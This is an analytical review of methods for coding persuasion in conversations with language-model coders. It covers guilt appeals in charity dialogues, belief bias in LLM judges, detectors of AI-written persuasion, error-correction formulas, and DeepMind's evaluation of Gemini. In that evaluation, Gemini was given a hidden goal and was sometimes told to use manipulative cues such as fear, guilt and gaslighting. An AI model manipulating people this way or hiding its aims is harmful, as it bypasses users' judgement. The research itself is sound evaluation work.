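Persuaders choose what to say next partly from how the listener is responding. Studies of compliance-gaining have repeatedly found that a persuader's next message after a refusal tends to be ruder and more aggressive. Appeals to guilt may therefore be a response to reluctant listeners who were already unlikely to donate. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their figures on timing support it. When guilt first appeared early in the dialogue, 45.9% of listeners donated, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late group differed significantly from the 56.0% who donated in dialogues without guilt.

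Reverse causation should be strongest for late guilt appeals, because a persuader whose listener agreed in the third turn has no reason to apply pressure in the ninth. Early appeals are a fairer test, since the persuader knows less about the listener. They still show a 10-point deficit, but with 37 dialogues, chance alone could easily produce that. The smaller deficit for early appeals doesn't prove that reluctance came first, because guilt might also do more harm late in a conversation, when the persuader has no time left to repair the mood.

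A separate coding of the listeners can be used to estimate how much of the gap in donation rates reluctance could explain. For *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020) had two trained annotators label resistance in the same corpus, with a kappa of 0.806. They found it in 166 dialogues, 22% of which ended in a donation, compared with 60% of the other 851. If guilt had no effect and half of the 104 dialogues Qwen labelled as using guilt were among the 166, the guilt dialogues would have a donation rate of 41% and the rest 55%. That gap of 14 points is about 60% of the one observed. For resistance to explain the whole gap, about 72% of the guilt dialogues would have to involve it, and persuaders would have to have used guilt in 45% of resistant dialogues and 3% of the others. That difference is large but not absurd, and some reluctant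 listeners were probably too polite to be coded as resisting.

The link may be stronger because each model was given up to five earlier turns, which could include a refusal, when labelling the persuader's reply. "Don't you want to help?" sounds like a reproach after "Not today", but as an opening line it is closer to an ordinary emotional appeal. If a model labels the sentence as guilt because of the refusal, the label already contains some of the outcome it is supposed to predict. All three models would share this tendency, so replication across them can't rule it out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which tested language models on business texts, found that context shifted their annotations by 69 to 85 points, compared with 12 to 13 for ambiguity in the concept. Relabelling the guilt turns without the listener's replies would be a simple check, though it would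 also remove context that a good coder needs.

The shared context also limits a promising statistical remedy. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) shows how three or more imperfect labels can replace a perfect one in this kind of analysis. The method assumes that the coders' errors are independent once the true label and measured features of the text are known. Three models that all mislabel a reply to a refusal as guilt would violate this assumption, unless the measured features include the refusal.

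Petrova and colleagues try to separate the effect of guilt from that of reluctance by controlling for the listener's average sentiment and interest, as labelled by Qwen. The odds of a donation are about 62% lower in guilt dialogues before this adjustment and 40% lower after it. The remaining difference is hard to interpret because the average covers the whole conversation. The adjustment removes some of guilt's real effect if guilt upset the listener, but too little of the effect of reluctance if the sentiment labels miss quiet reluctance. Listeners did respond badly to guilt, with an average sentiment of +0.02 in the next turn against +0.37 overall, but a reluctant listener might have responded badly to anything. Sentiment in the turn before the guilt appeal would be more useful, and anyone could calculate it from the released labels.

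The same problem affects most attempts to learn from transcripts which tactics work. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) studied crisis counselling, where a counsellor may sound positive because the client is easy to help. They found that simple correlations often overstate how much the counsellor's behaviour matters. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) point out that randomly assigning people to different chatbots doesn't solve this, because each person's replies still shape what the chatbot says next. To measure the effect of a guilt appeal, a researcher would have to choose a point in the conversation and randomly decide whether the next message uses guilt, keeping everything before it the same, which is easier with a chatbot than with a human persuader.

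Research on guilt appeals in general is also evidence against a large backfire effect. *When guilt works*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 7,512 participants, found a small average effect in the persuader's favour (0.19 standard deviations). That average combines behaviour with attitudes and feelings, including guilt itself, so it doesn't show that guilt raises donations. But it fits poorly with guilt cutting donations by 23 points, and better with much of that gap existing before the persuader tried guilt.

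### How well the categories predict donations

None of the 11 categories was significantly associated with donating once Petrova and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They then used the nine most common ones together to predict who donated, and measured the result with McFadden's pseudo R²:

pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the predictors / log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood measures how probable the actual donations are under a statistical model. Without predictors, the model gives every dialogue the same 54% chance of ending in a donation. A pseudo R² of 0 means that the predictors add nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. The categories reached about 0.015, whichever language model did the labelling. Given one dialogue that ended in a donation and one that didn't, a statistical model using the categories would correctly identify the one with the donation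 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Adding the listener's sentiment and interest raised the pseudo R² to about 0.08. Some increase was inevitable, because a listener who says "Sure, I'll give" scores as positive and interested. The figure is still surprisingly low, partly because 88 people agreed to give and then gave nothing. Labels can't predict a decision that the conversation doesn't reveal, so a fair standard for the categories is a pseudo R² well below 1.

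Petrova and colleagues take the result to mean that identifying strategies isn't enough to explain persuasion. They also mention three methodological explanations, all plausible: the labels are noisy, each turn gets only one label, and the analysis records only whether a category appeared. The last causes a serious loss of detail in dialogues that average 4.4 different strategies, especially for categories such as norms and morality, which appear in most dialogues.

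Random labelling errors would affect the estimate in a predictable way. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in which a coder got 15% of outcomes wrong at random, which shrank the estimated effect from a true value of 1.0 to 0.62. Two coders with about 94% accuracy produced worse estimates, 0.37 and 1.43, because their errors depended on which treatment the patient had received. Errors in a predictor, such as a strategy label, can cause similar problems. The true link between categories and donations could therefore be stronger than 0.015 suggests, but better accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee a better estimate.

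The human labels offer a partial test of all three explanations, since people coded each sentence separately. These labels didn't predict donations well either. Of Wang and colleagues' ten strategies, only information about how to donate was significantly associated with donations, without any correction for multiple tests. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues add that listeners who already meant to donate may have asked how to do it.

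In *RESPER*, Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021) gave a neural network the whole sequence of human-coded persuasion strategies, rather than only whether each was present. Its macro-F1, the average of F1 over donors and non-donors, was 0.588, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The network scored 0.618 with the sequence of the listener's resisting moves and 0.646 with both sequences. The order and repetition of strategies therefore don't seem to carry a strong signal, though a few hundred dialogues are little training data for a neural network. The listener's moves unsurprisingly predicted donation slightly better, since one of them is an outright refusal to donate.

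The narrow version of Petrova and colleagues' conclusion is well supported: in this corpus, the kinds of appeal a persuader used were weak predictors of whether the listener gave. But the choice of strategy may still matter, because skilled persuaders can hide the effect of a good tactic by using it where it is needed. Tian and colleagues describe persuaders who used a credibility appeal to answer doubts about where the money goes. Suppose such appeals raise a sceptical listener's chance of donating from 30% to 50%, persuaders use them only on sceptics, and everyone else donates half the time. Donation rates would then be 50% with or without the label, and the analysis would miss the appeals' effect on sceptics.

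## Two tests of bias in language models used as coders

The three models that labelled the charity appeals often disagreed, but even if they had always agreed, they could have shared a bias. A researcher can test for such a bias by changing a feature of the text that should not affect its label and checking whether the label changes. Recent experiments have varied two such features that matter for AI transcripts: which side of a question the text takes, and whether a person or a model wrote it.

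### Changing the claim

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. The collection has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims: 473 matters of opinion, 442 pieces of misinformation and 348 harmful statements. It includes arguments with matching structure for opposing positions, and some of these arguments are bare one-sentence assertions.

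In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither sentence offers a reason. For harmful claims, the average gap between a statement and its negation ranged from 0.78 to 2.56 points among the models with published figures. For misinformation, one model's average gap reached 3.4 points out of a possible 6. Well-made arguments for a position the model rejected could score 1 or 2, while a bare assertion of the opposite scored 6 or 7.

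The researchers also built 2,947 minimal pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. GPT-4o mini gave "Atheists are moral" a 5, "Muslims are moral" a 3 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed didn't help much. None of four prompts removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, and explicit instructions to set agreement aside widened it in 35% to 43% of conditions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that grade answers against a supplied reference answer. The models' own knowledge interferes with their grading, and common changes to the prompt don't fix this.

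True sentences may be more persuasive because readers are more likely to accept them, which would justify the models' higher scores. To test whether belief drives the scores, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, mostly between one and two points, but they show that beliefs acquired in training can cause the bias.

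The researchers also say that the experiment rules out sensible truth-tracking, because there is no truth about an invented person. That seems too strong. After a thousand flattering documents, the model has much the same grounds for believing in Anvik's honesty as for believing that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, so a judge that favours plausible claims would behave the same way in both cases. It hardly matters for coding which description is right, because anyone using a codebook about rhetoric must be able to set the claim's plausibility aside.

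Most of the models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. But DeepSeek v3.2, one of the largest and newest, had a gap of 2.51 points on harmful claims, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

### From scores to labels

Zahraei and colleagues never asked a model to name a technique. Their analysis of the models' reasoning gives some idea of what might happen. They looked at bare assertions that scored 5 or more despite containing no evidence, and found three kinds of failure:

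- In 1% of cases, the model cited specific studies or institutions that the sentence didn't mention.
- In 11%, it credited the sentence with a scientific consensus or expert opinion that wasn't there.
- In 88%, it acknowledged that evidence was missing and gave a high score anyway.

A coder deciding whether to apply "evidence-based persuasion" has to notice whether there is any evidence, and the models did notice in 88% of these failures, which is partly good news for coding. The other 12% are more worrying, because a model that reads "Vaccines do not cause autism" as resting on numerous studies would presumably label it as an appeal to evidence or authority. Belief may therefore distort labels less often than it distorts scores, but the labeling errors would tend to credit the side the model agrees with for respectable techniques it didn't use.

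Labels that contain a judgement are probably more exposed to bias. To apply "exaggeration" or "biased information", a coder has to decide how far the claim departs from the facts. This could matter for the health videos about cow urine, because the models that tagged them presumably all treated the debunkers as correct. An easy, direct test would be to attach the claim "nine out of ten doctors recommend it" to a treatment that works and to one that doesn't, and check whether the models apply the authority label equally often.

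Belief bias could also be mistaken for a difference between human and chatbot persuaders, because chatbots mostly defend positions that language models accept, while people on forums defend a wider range. Persuasive wording can also sway an LLM judge, as *Can You Trick the Grader?* found with incorrect answers to maths problems.

### Changing the author

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI texts with roughly the same content. The human texts came from three collections already labeled for persuasion: news articles, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView. Four models each paraphrased every persuasive text, rewrote it once to make the persuasion subtler and once to make it stronger, and wrote a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The benchmark, Persuaficial, has about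 65,000 AI texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian. Two annotators checked 400 of the English ones and agreed that 88% were valid. Most of the rest contained small factual changes.

The same four models then acted as detectors and decided whether each text contained persuasion. These are their F1 scores on the English news sample:

| Detector | Human text | AI paraphrase | AI, subtler | AI, stronger | AI, from summary |
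|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The other five languages show the same pattern. Averaged over all the English data, F1 was 20% lower for subtle persuasion than for human text, 5% higher for stronger persuasion and 10% higher for texts written from a summary.

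F1 understates how much the detectors missed. Only the persuasive texts had AI versions, so each detector seems to have classified the same non-persuasive human texts in every column, which would leave its false alarms unchanged. With equal numbers of persuasive and non-persuasive texts, recall is then proportional to F1 / (2 − F1). By this calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini detected persuasion about 57% less often in subtly persuasive AI texts than in the human originals, and about 38% more often in the texts written from summaries. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures are about 20% less often and 13% more often.

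The paraphrases are the fairest test of measurement invariance because they were meant to preserve the content and strength of the persuasion. F1 on them was less than 1% lower on average, so machine prose alone doesn't seem to keep these detectors from finding persuasion.

The drop for subtle persuasion is harder to interpret. The prompt asked for persuasion that was harder to detect, and if a rewrite contains less persuasion, a good coder should find less. Modzelewski and colleagues don't report how often people would find the persuasion in these texts without knowing it was supposed to be there. Still, the subtle rewrites used "might" and plain declarative sentences more often than the human originals did, and everyday chatbot advice probably does too. A coder that relies on exclamations and commands could therefore find nearly all the persuasion in a chatbot's sales pitch but much less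 of it in the same chatbot's advice about a mortgage.

The ChangeMyView results provide little evidence either way. The detectors' F1 there was 0.62 to 0.67 on human text, and a detector that called every text persuasive would score 0.667. Scores near that level are roughly what one would expect if nearly everyone in the collection is trying to change someone's mind.

The benchmark has no AI texts without persuasion, so it can't show how often detectors wrongly find persuasion in AI text. It also doesn't test whether they can identify which technique a text uses, which is harder. *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 238 Polish dialogues, using 11 emotional techniques such as guilt, shame and fear. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached an F1 of 0.51. GPT-4o's precision was also 0.51, similar to that of most of the others,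 but its recall was only 0.15. These scores may be too high, because a dialogue entered the collection only if a model had already identified one of its techniques correctly. *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test by many of the same researchers, found a best F1 of 0.31 for 58 techniques. Current models may well do better, but researchers who use them still need to measure how well they do.

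Evidence from related tasks is mixed. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM judged stories without knowing who had written them. The people found AI and human stories largely alike, with significant differences on only two of 11 dimensions, while the LLM strongly favoured the AI stories. Hiding the author therefore doesn't remove all bias, but it is still worth doing, because in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) LLM judges valued texts less when the label named a language model than when it named a person.

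*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between a model's accuracy in rating human text (87%) and its accuracy in rating its own (77%). With a ten-point gap in the sample, this result is weak evidence that the true gap is zero.

### Detectors trained on human news

Jose and colleagues trained propaganda detectors on human-written news articles that Da San Martino's team had annotated. The detectors used RoBERTa, an older and much smaller kind of language model. One classified whole articles as propaganda or not, and six others each checked individual sentences for one technique. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 then wrote propaganda and neutral articles for the detectors to label.

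Three annotators coded 200 of Llama's articles blind. The detector agreed with them very well on whether an article was propaganda (kappa 0.86 to 0.97), slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.81 to 0.85). Agreement was lower on how often each technique appeared in an article. The kappas below count near misses as partial agreement.

| Technique | Two annotators | Detector and annotator |
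|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.66 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.77 to 0.78 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Name-calling | 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27 to 0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.37 |

Jose and colleagues dropped the "doubt" category from the analysis. The detector was about as good as another person at identifying loaded language, but clearly worse at identifying appeals to fear, which showed one of the study's largest differences. GPT-4o's propaganda contained about four times as many appeals to fear as human propaganda, and three times as much flag-waving. Detector error probably can't explain a fourfold difference. But the annotators checked only Llama's articles, so the figures for GPT-4o and Mistral rely on the assumption that the detectors make similar mistakes on text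 that nobody coded by hand. There is also no matching kappa for human articles, only F1 scores for single sentences.

The detectors' mistakes suggest how error rates could differ between sources. The flag-waving detector reacted to phrases such as "our state", even in a message of thanks after an earthquake. The fear detector flagged a factual report about when the next large earthquake might strike. A source that uses more of these phrases will produce more false alarms, whether or not it contains more propaganda.

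The detector called none of GPT-4o's neutral articles propaganda, but 14.4% of Llama's and 24.5% of Mistral's. Jose and colleagues count these as misclassifications. If so, the detector's false-alarm rate differed for each model, and even a comparison between chatbots would need separate checks. However, the articles are called "neutral" only because the models were prompted to write neutrally. In the blind check of Llama's articles, annotators upheld between 84% and 100% of the detector's propaganda verdicts, so some of the supposed false alarms may have been correct.

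### How unequal errors create a difference

Suppose people and chatbots each use a technique in 10% of their turns. An LLM coder finds 90% of the real instances in both groups. Among turns without the technique, it wrongly applies the label to 2% of those by people and 10% of those by chatbots, perhaps because it misclassifies explanations as persuasion.

| Per 1,000 turns | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
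| Turns with the technique | 100 | 100 |
| Real instances found | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 18 | 90 |
| Total reported | 108 (10.8%) | 180 (18.0%) |

The study would report that chatbots use the technique two-thirds more often than people do. The usual reliability check might not reveal the problem. The coder's kappa against the true labels is 0.85 on the human turns and 0.59 on the AI turns, but a researcher who tested it on an equal mix of both would get 0.70, which many readers would accept.

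The general formula is:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the AI turns, this is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. For the human turns, it is (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.10. Epidemiologists call the second formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models, with both error rates estimated from a human-labelled sample.

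The researcher has to measure the coder's errors separately on human turns and AI turns. If the errors are measured only on human turns and applied to both groups, the corrected rate for AI is (0.18 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 18.2%, and the correction widens the false gap from 7.2 points to 8.2.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real data. Two LLM judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the first judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The second judge's figures for the same models were 0.18 and 0.53. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so the bias grows as that difference shrinks, and the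 correction is riskiest for weak coders.

Researchers sometimes apply error rates measured on text from one source to text from another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, measured a judge's error rates on pairs of reviews that included AI-written ones and applied them to pairs written only by people. The paper calls the assumption that the rates are the same for both plausible but untested.

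The formula also fails when the coder finds almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that caught about 20% of the known kinds of fault in a commercial chatbot and reported none in one set of conversations. A reported rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate is. GPT-4o failed to find any fear appeals in the health videos, so the formula has the same problem there.

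### Correcting the counts

The basic remedy is for people to blind-code a random sample from each source, if possible without knowing who wrote the text. They should check each category separately, because a coder's accuracy can vary between categories. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between human and LLM ratings of AI-written samples ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

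Prediction-powered inference uses such a sample more efficiently than the formula above. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them with the machine's:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (machine rate in all turns − machine rate in the sample)

Suppose people find the technique in 10% of 200 AI turns. The machine finds it in 16% of those turns and 18% of the full collection, which suggests that the technique is slightly rarer in the sample than in the collection. The method multiplies this 2-point difference by a weight and adds the result to the human rate. It chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.5, so the estimate is 11%. The machine's over-labeling cancels out because it affects both machine rates equally.

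With the error rates in the example above, 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points. Adding an unlimited number of machine labels through prediction-powered inference cuts this to about 3.2 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula with the same 200 turns gives about 5.2 points, which is worse than using the human labels alone. With prediction-powered inference, thousands of machine labels add only as much precision as about 130 extra human labels on the AI turns. On the human turns, where the coder makes fewer mistakes, they add as much as about 520.

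Design-based correction applies a similar idea to regressions, such as a test of whether guilt appeals go with fewer donations. People code a random sample of turns, each chosen with a known probability. For each of these turns, the researcher subtracts the machine's label from the human label, divides the difference by that probability, and adds the result to the machine's label. If people check one turn in ten and change a machine's 1 to 0, the corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The correction is this large because it also accounts for errors in the nine turns that nobody checked. The corrected labels are therefore right on average, though not meaningful for a single turn.

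*Large Language Model Hacking* found that these corrections brought false positives down to the expected level but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels gave a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. For a small study of AI persuasion, it may be better to hand-code a few hundred turns and use no machine labels.

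Running several coder models helps only against errors they don't share, and all 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested had the belief bias.

### How often the coder changes the conclusion

The largest estimate comes from *Large Language Model Hacking*, which tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from different models and prompts. Judged against results based on human labels, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong for the best models and half for the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false positives. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models coding ideology or the framing of an issue, tasks that are probably closer to coding persuasion techniques. It approached 70% for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

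Results can be biased even when a model codes accurately. Yang and Wang had eight models score essays from a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 children. Human scores gave an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, and the model that agreed best with the human graders didn't come closest to the human result. A second reanalysis used a study which had found that Russian state television news tended to credit officials with good economic news. Some models reproduced this finding, while the results from others suggested that the broadcasts tended to blame officials for bad news.

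In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), accuracy in sorting questions by type ranged from 0.61 to 0.90 depending on how the prompt was worded. Yet *Large Language Model Hacking* attributes less than 1% of the explained variation in risk to prompt choices. Both findings can be true if wording matters a great deal on a few tasks but no style of prompt is reliably better across all tasks. In that case, a researcher would have to test several wordings on the actual codebook.

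### LLM coders and research assistants

A wrong-conclusion rate of 31% is hard to judge without knowing how often a second team of people would also have reached a different conclusion. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, make that comparison on a small scale. They took messages from three published experiments, in which players made promises, led teams or bargained over money. Three newly hired research assistants recoded each set, as did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. The study used the majority label from each group.

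The models' average kappa with the new assistants was 0.750 over 16 categories, compared with 0.682 between the new assistants and the original coders. The second figure may be low because the original coders had worked under different instructions. When Baranski and colleagues compared individual coders who had received the same materials, kappa was 0.681 between an assistant and a model and 0.668 between two assistants. The machine coding cost $185 and took under eight hours, while the assistants cost over $1,000 and took more than five weeks.

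The conclusions held up about as well when models replaced human coders as when one group of human coders replaced another. In 12 statistical tests from the original papers, replacing the assistants' labels with the models' never changed the direction of an effect and changed its significance twice. Replacing the original human labels with the new assistants' changed the direction once and the significance three times. Twelve tests are too few to show that models are better, but they suggest that part of the 31% is ordinary disagreement about ambiguous text, which human recoding would also produce.

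Baranski and colleagues also explain why matching an assistant may not be enough. Suppose an assistant's labels are right 90% of the time, and a model that imitates the assistant matches those labels 82% of the time. The model is then right only 75.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.82 plus 0.10 × 0.18), even though it agrees with this assistant as often as a second assistant would. In their simulation, a real effect of 15 percentage points shrank to about 12 with the assistant's labels and 8 with the model's. Their actual results look better than this worst case, presumably because the models classify the messages directly.

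The models failed most clearly at detecting discussion of offers that excluded one of three players. The assistants found such discussion in 40% of conversations, but the models found it in only 20.5% because they misread shorthand like "50-50 me you?". After the researchers explained the shorthand in the prompt, the models found it in 43.1%, and kappa rose from 0.462 to 0.758. The researchers wrote the explanation after reading disagreements in the same conversations, so 0.758 probably overstates agreement slightly. Adding more models helped only modestly, which the researchers attribute to shared biases.

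*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) found similar weaknesses in a newer model. GPT-5.4 agreed strongly with the median human rating of interview answers under three versions of the prompt. Of the 40 largest disagreements, 10 involved very short replies such as "mm-hmm" and 19 involved language specific to the speaker's culture or job. People write and talk like this far more often than chatbots do, so an LLM coder that matches trained human coders on average could still miss more persuasion in human transcripts than in AI ones.

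## Google DeepMind's count of manipulative cues in Gemini conversations

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, tests new models for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of potentially severe risk, which also include cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laboratory measures it and reports how many manipulative cues an LLM coder found in Gemini's messages. A developer could use such a count when deciding whether to release a model, so labeling errors could affect that decision.

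The count covers only manipulation, which the researchers treat as the harmful part of persuasion. Manipulation bypasses people's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, instead of giving them facts and sound reasons to assess, as rational persuasion does. Counting only manipulation avoids the main problem with labels such as Logical Appeal, which fit almost any explanation. It also makes coding harder, because coders have to tell a fair warning from an exaggerated one.

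### Process and outcome

The study builds on the distinction El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) drew between outcome harm and process harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Outcome harm comes from what people end up believing or doing. Honest persuasion can cause it too, as when a chatbot's sound arguments for a healthier diet set off an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the way manipulation interferes with a person's judgement, whatever they then decide. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight.

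Akbulut and colleagues measure process by the share of Gemini's responses that contain a manipulative cue, and outcome by whether participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. Both measures are proxies for harm. For example, a participant who comes to support a high-speed railway after hearing good arguments for it counts towards the outcome measure, although nobody is worse off. The researchers call the outcome measure persuasive efficacy because it can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of good arguments.

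The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India) and three domains (public policy, finance and health). In the policy studies, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, from 0 to 100. They then learned more about it and rated it again. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a fictional campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a cautious fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements.

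About a third of the participants read static cards about their topic that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Under "explicit steering", its instructions were to use specific manipulative cues. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions gave it the goal without mentioning cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Since the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures the effect of a conversation beyond that of partisan reading material.

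### Eight cues

The LLM coder looked for eight cues:

- Appeal to fear: exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
- Appeal to guilt: making someone feel that they have acted wrongly, or would do so by not acting.
- Othering and maligning: giving an out-group negative traits or unfairly blaming it.
- Doubt in the environment: raising questions about information from the people around the user or from institutions such as the news media.
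- Doubt in the user's perception: questioning the user's abilities, memory or view of events, which includes gaslighting.
- False promises: tempting someone with a reward that is highly unlikely and that the speaker can't guarantee.
- Social conformity pressure: pushing someone to follow the norms of another person or a group.
- False urgency or scarcity: hurrying someone by stressing a deadline or a shortage.

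Akbulut and colleagues say they drew the eight cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' work, after asking experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which cues most threaten people's ability to deliberate. That work maps six persuasive mechanisms: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies, and changes to how a choice is presented. Most of the eight cues come from the manipulative strategies category. Urgency and scarcity aren't on the map, so they presumably came from the experts. The map also includes threats, which aren't among the eight cues.

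El-Sayed and colleagues had already adapted one item to a machine speaker. They replaced peer pressure with social conformity pressure because a chatbot can't belong to anyone's peer group. For example, a chatbot might say that most of society would oppose the user's decision. But the eight cues leave out the items that depend most on the speaker being a machine, including sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), claims to have feelings, and adapting a message to stored facts about the user. They also leave out fake expertise and selective use of evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues consider deception and manipulative strategies the mechanisms most likely to do harm, but false promises are the only one of the eight cues that clearly covers deception.

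Gemini was supposed to hide its goal in every conversation in the study, but the eight cues don't include concealing one's aim. Participants in the policy studies rated the chatbot as fairly balanced and objective, at 3.5 out of 5 when it had instructions to use cues and 3.7 when it didn't. Several philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, and by that definition the researchers could have counted nearly all of these conversations as manipulative. A conversation with a low cue count could therefore still be manipulative, and El-Sayed and colleagues describe even their longer list as only a starting point.

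### 30.3% and 8.8%

The LLM coder labelled every Gemini response in the policy studies, which included about 2,400 conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had been told to use cues, and in 8.8% when Gemini had been given only a goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues in both conditions.

The researchers asked Gemini for the kinds of cues they then counted, so the 30.3% figure shows that the coder can recognise at least some of the cues a model produces on request. It provides almost no evidence about how well the list covers the techniques a model might use, because a model told to use particular cues is unlikely to show a technique that isn't on the list. The figure doesn't measure recall either, because Gemini may have left the cues out of the other 69.7% of responses or used them in ways the coder missed.

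The 8.8% figure is more informative about how Gemini behaves, because nobody had asked for the cues. It is the share of responses that contained a cue, and each participant read at least five responses. If cues were scattered at random, 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one, compared with 84% under explicit steering. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares should be lower. But more than 8.8% of participants must have seen a cue, unless every response in the affected conversations contained one.

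The researchers also had a second model play the participant in simulated policy conversations. Cue rates were 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. When Gemini was instructed only to help the simulated participant reach a decision, the rate was 1.9%. These differences are good evidence of discriminant validity. They are much better evidence than the audit of everyday advice could offer, because nearly every response in that audit contained a technique before anyone asked the models to persuade.

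Doubt in the environment made up a larger share of the cues in that third version. This may be because the category's definition covers doubt whether or not it is justified. A chatbot that correctly warns a user about an unreliable news report would fit the definition, because the warning raises questions about information from the media. The topics may also have contributed to the larger share. One of the American proposals was to end federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, and it's hard to argue for that without suggesting that they are biased.

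### What a coder can see of intent

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing someone's capacity to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues had defined manipulative output by its likely effects on a user's decision-making, regardless of intent. Akbulut and El-Sayed worked on both papers, but there is a real dispute about whether manipulation must be deliberate.

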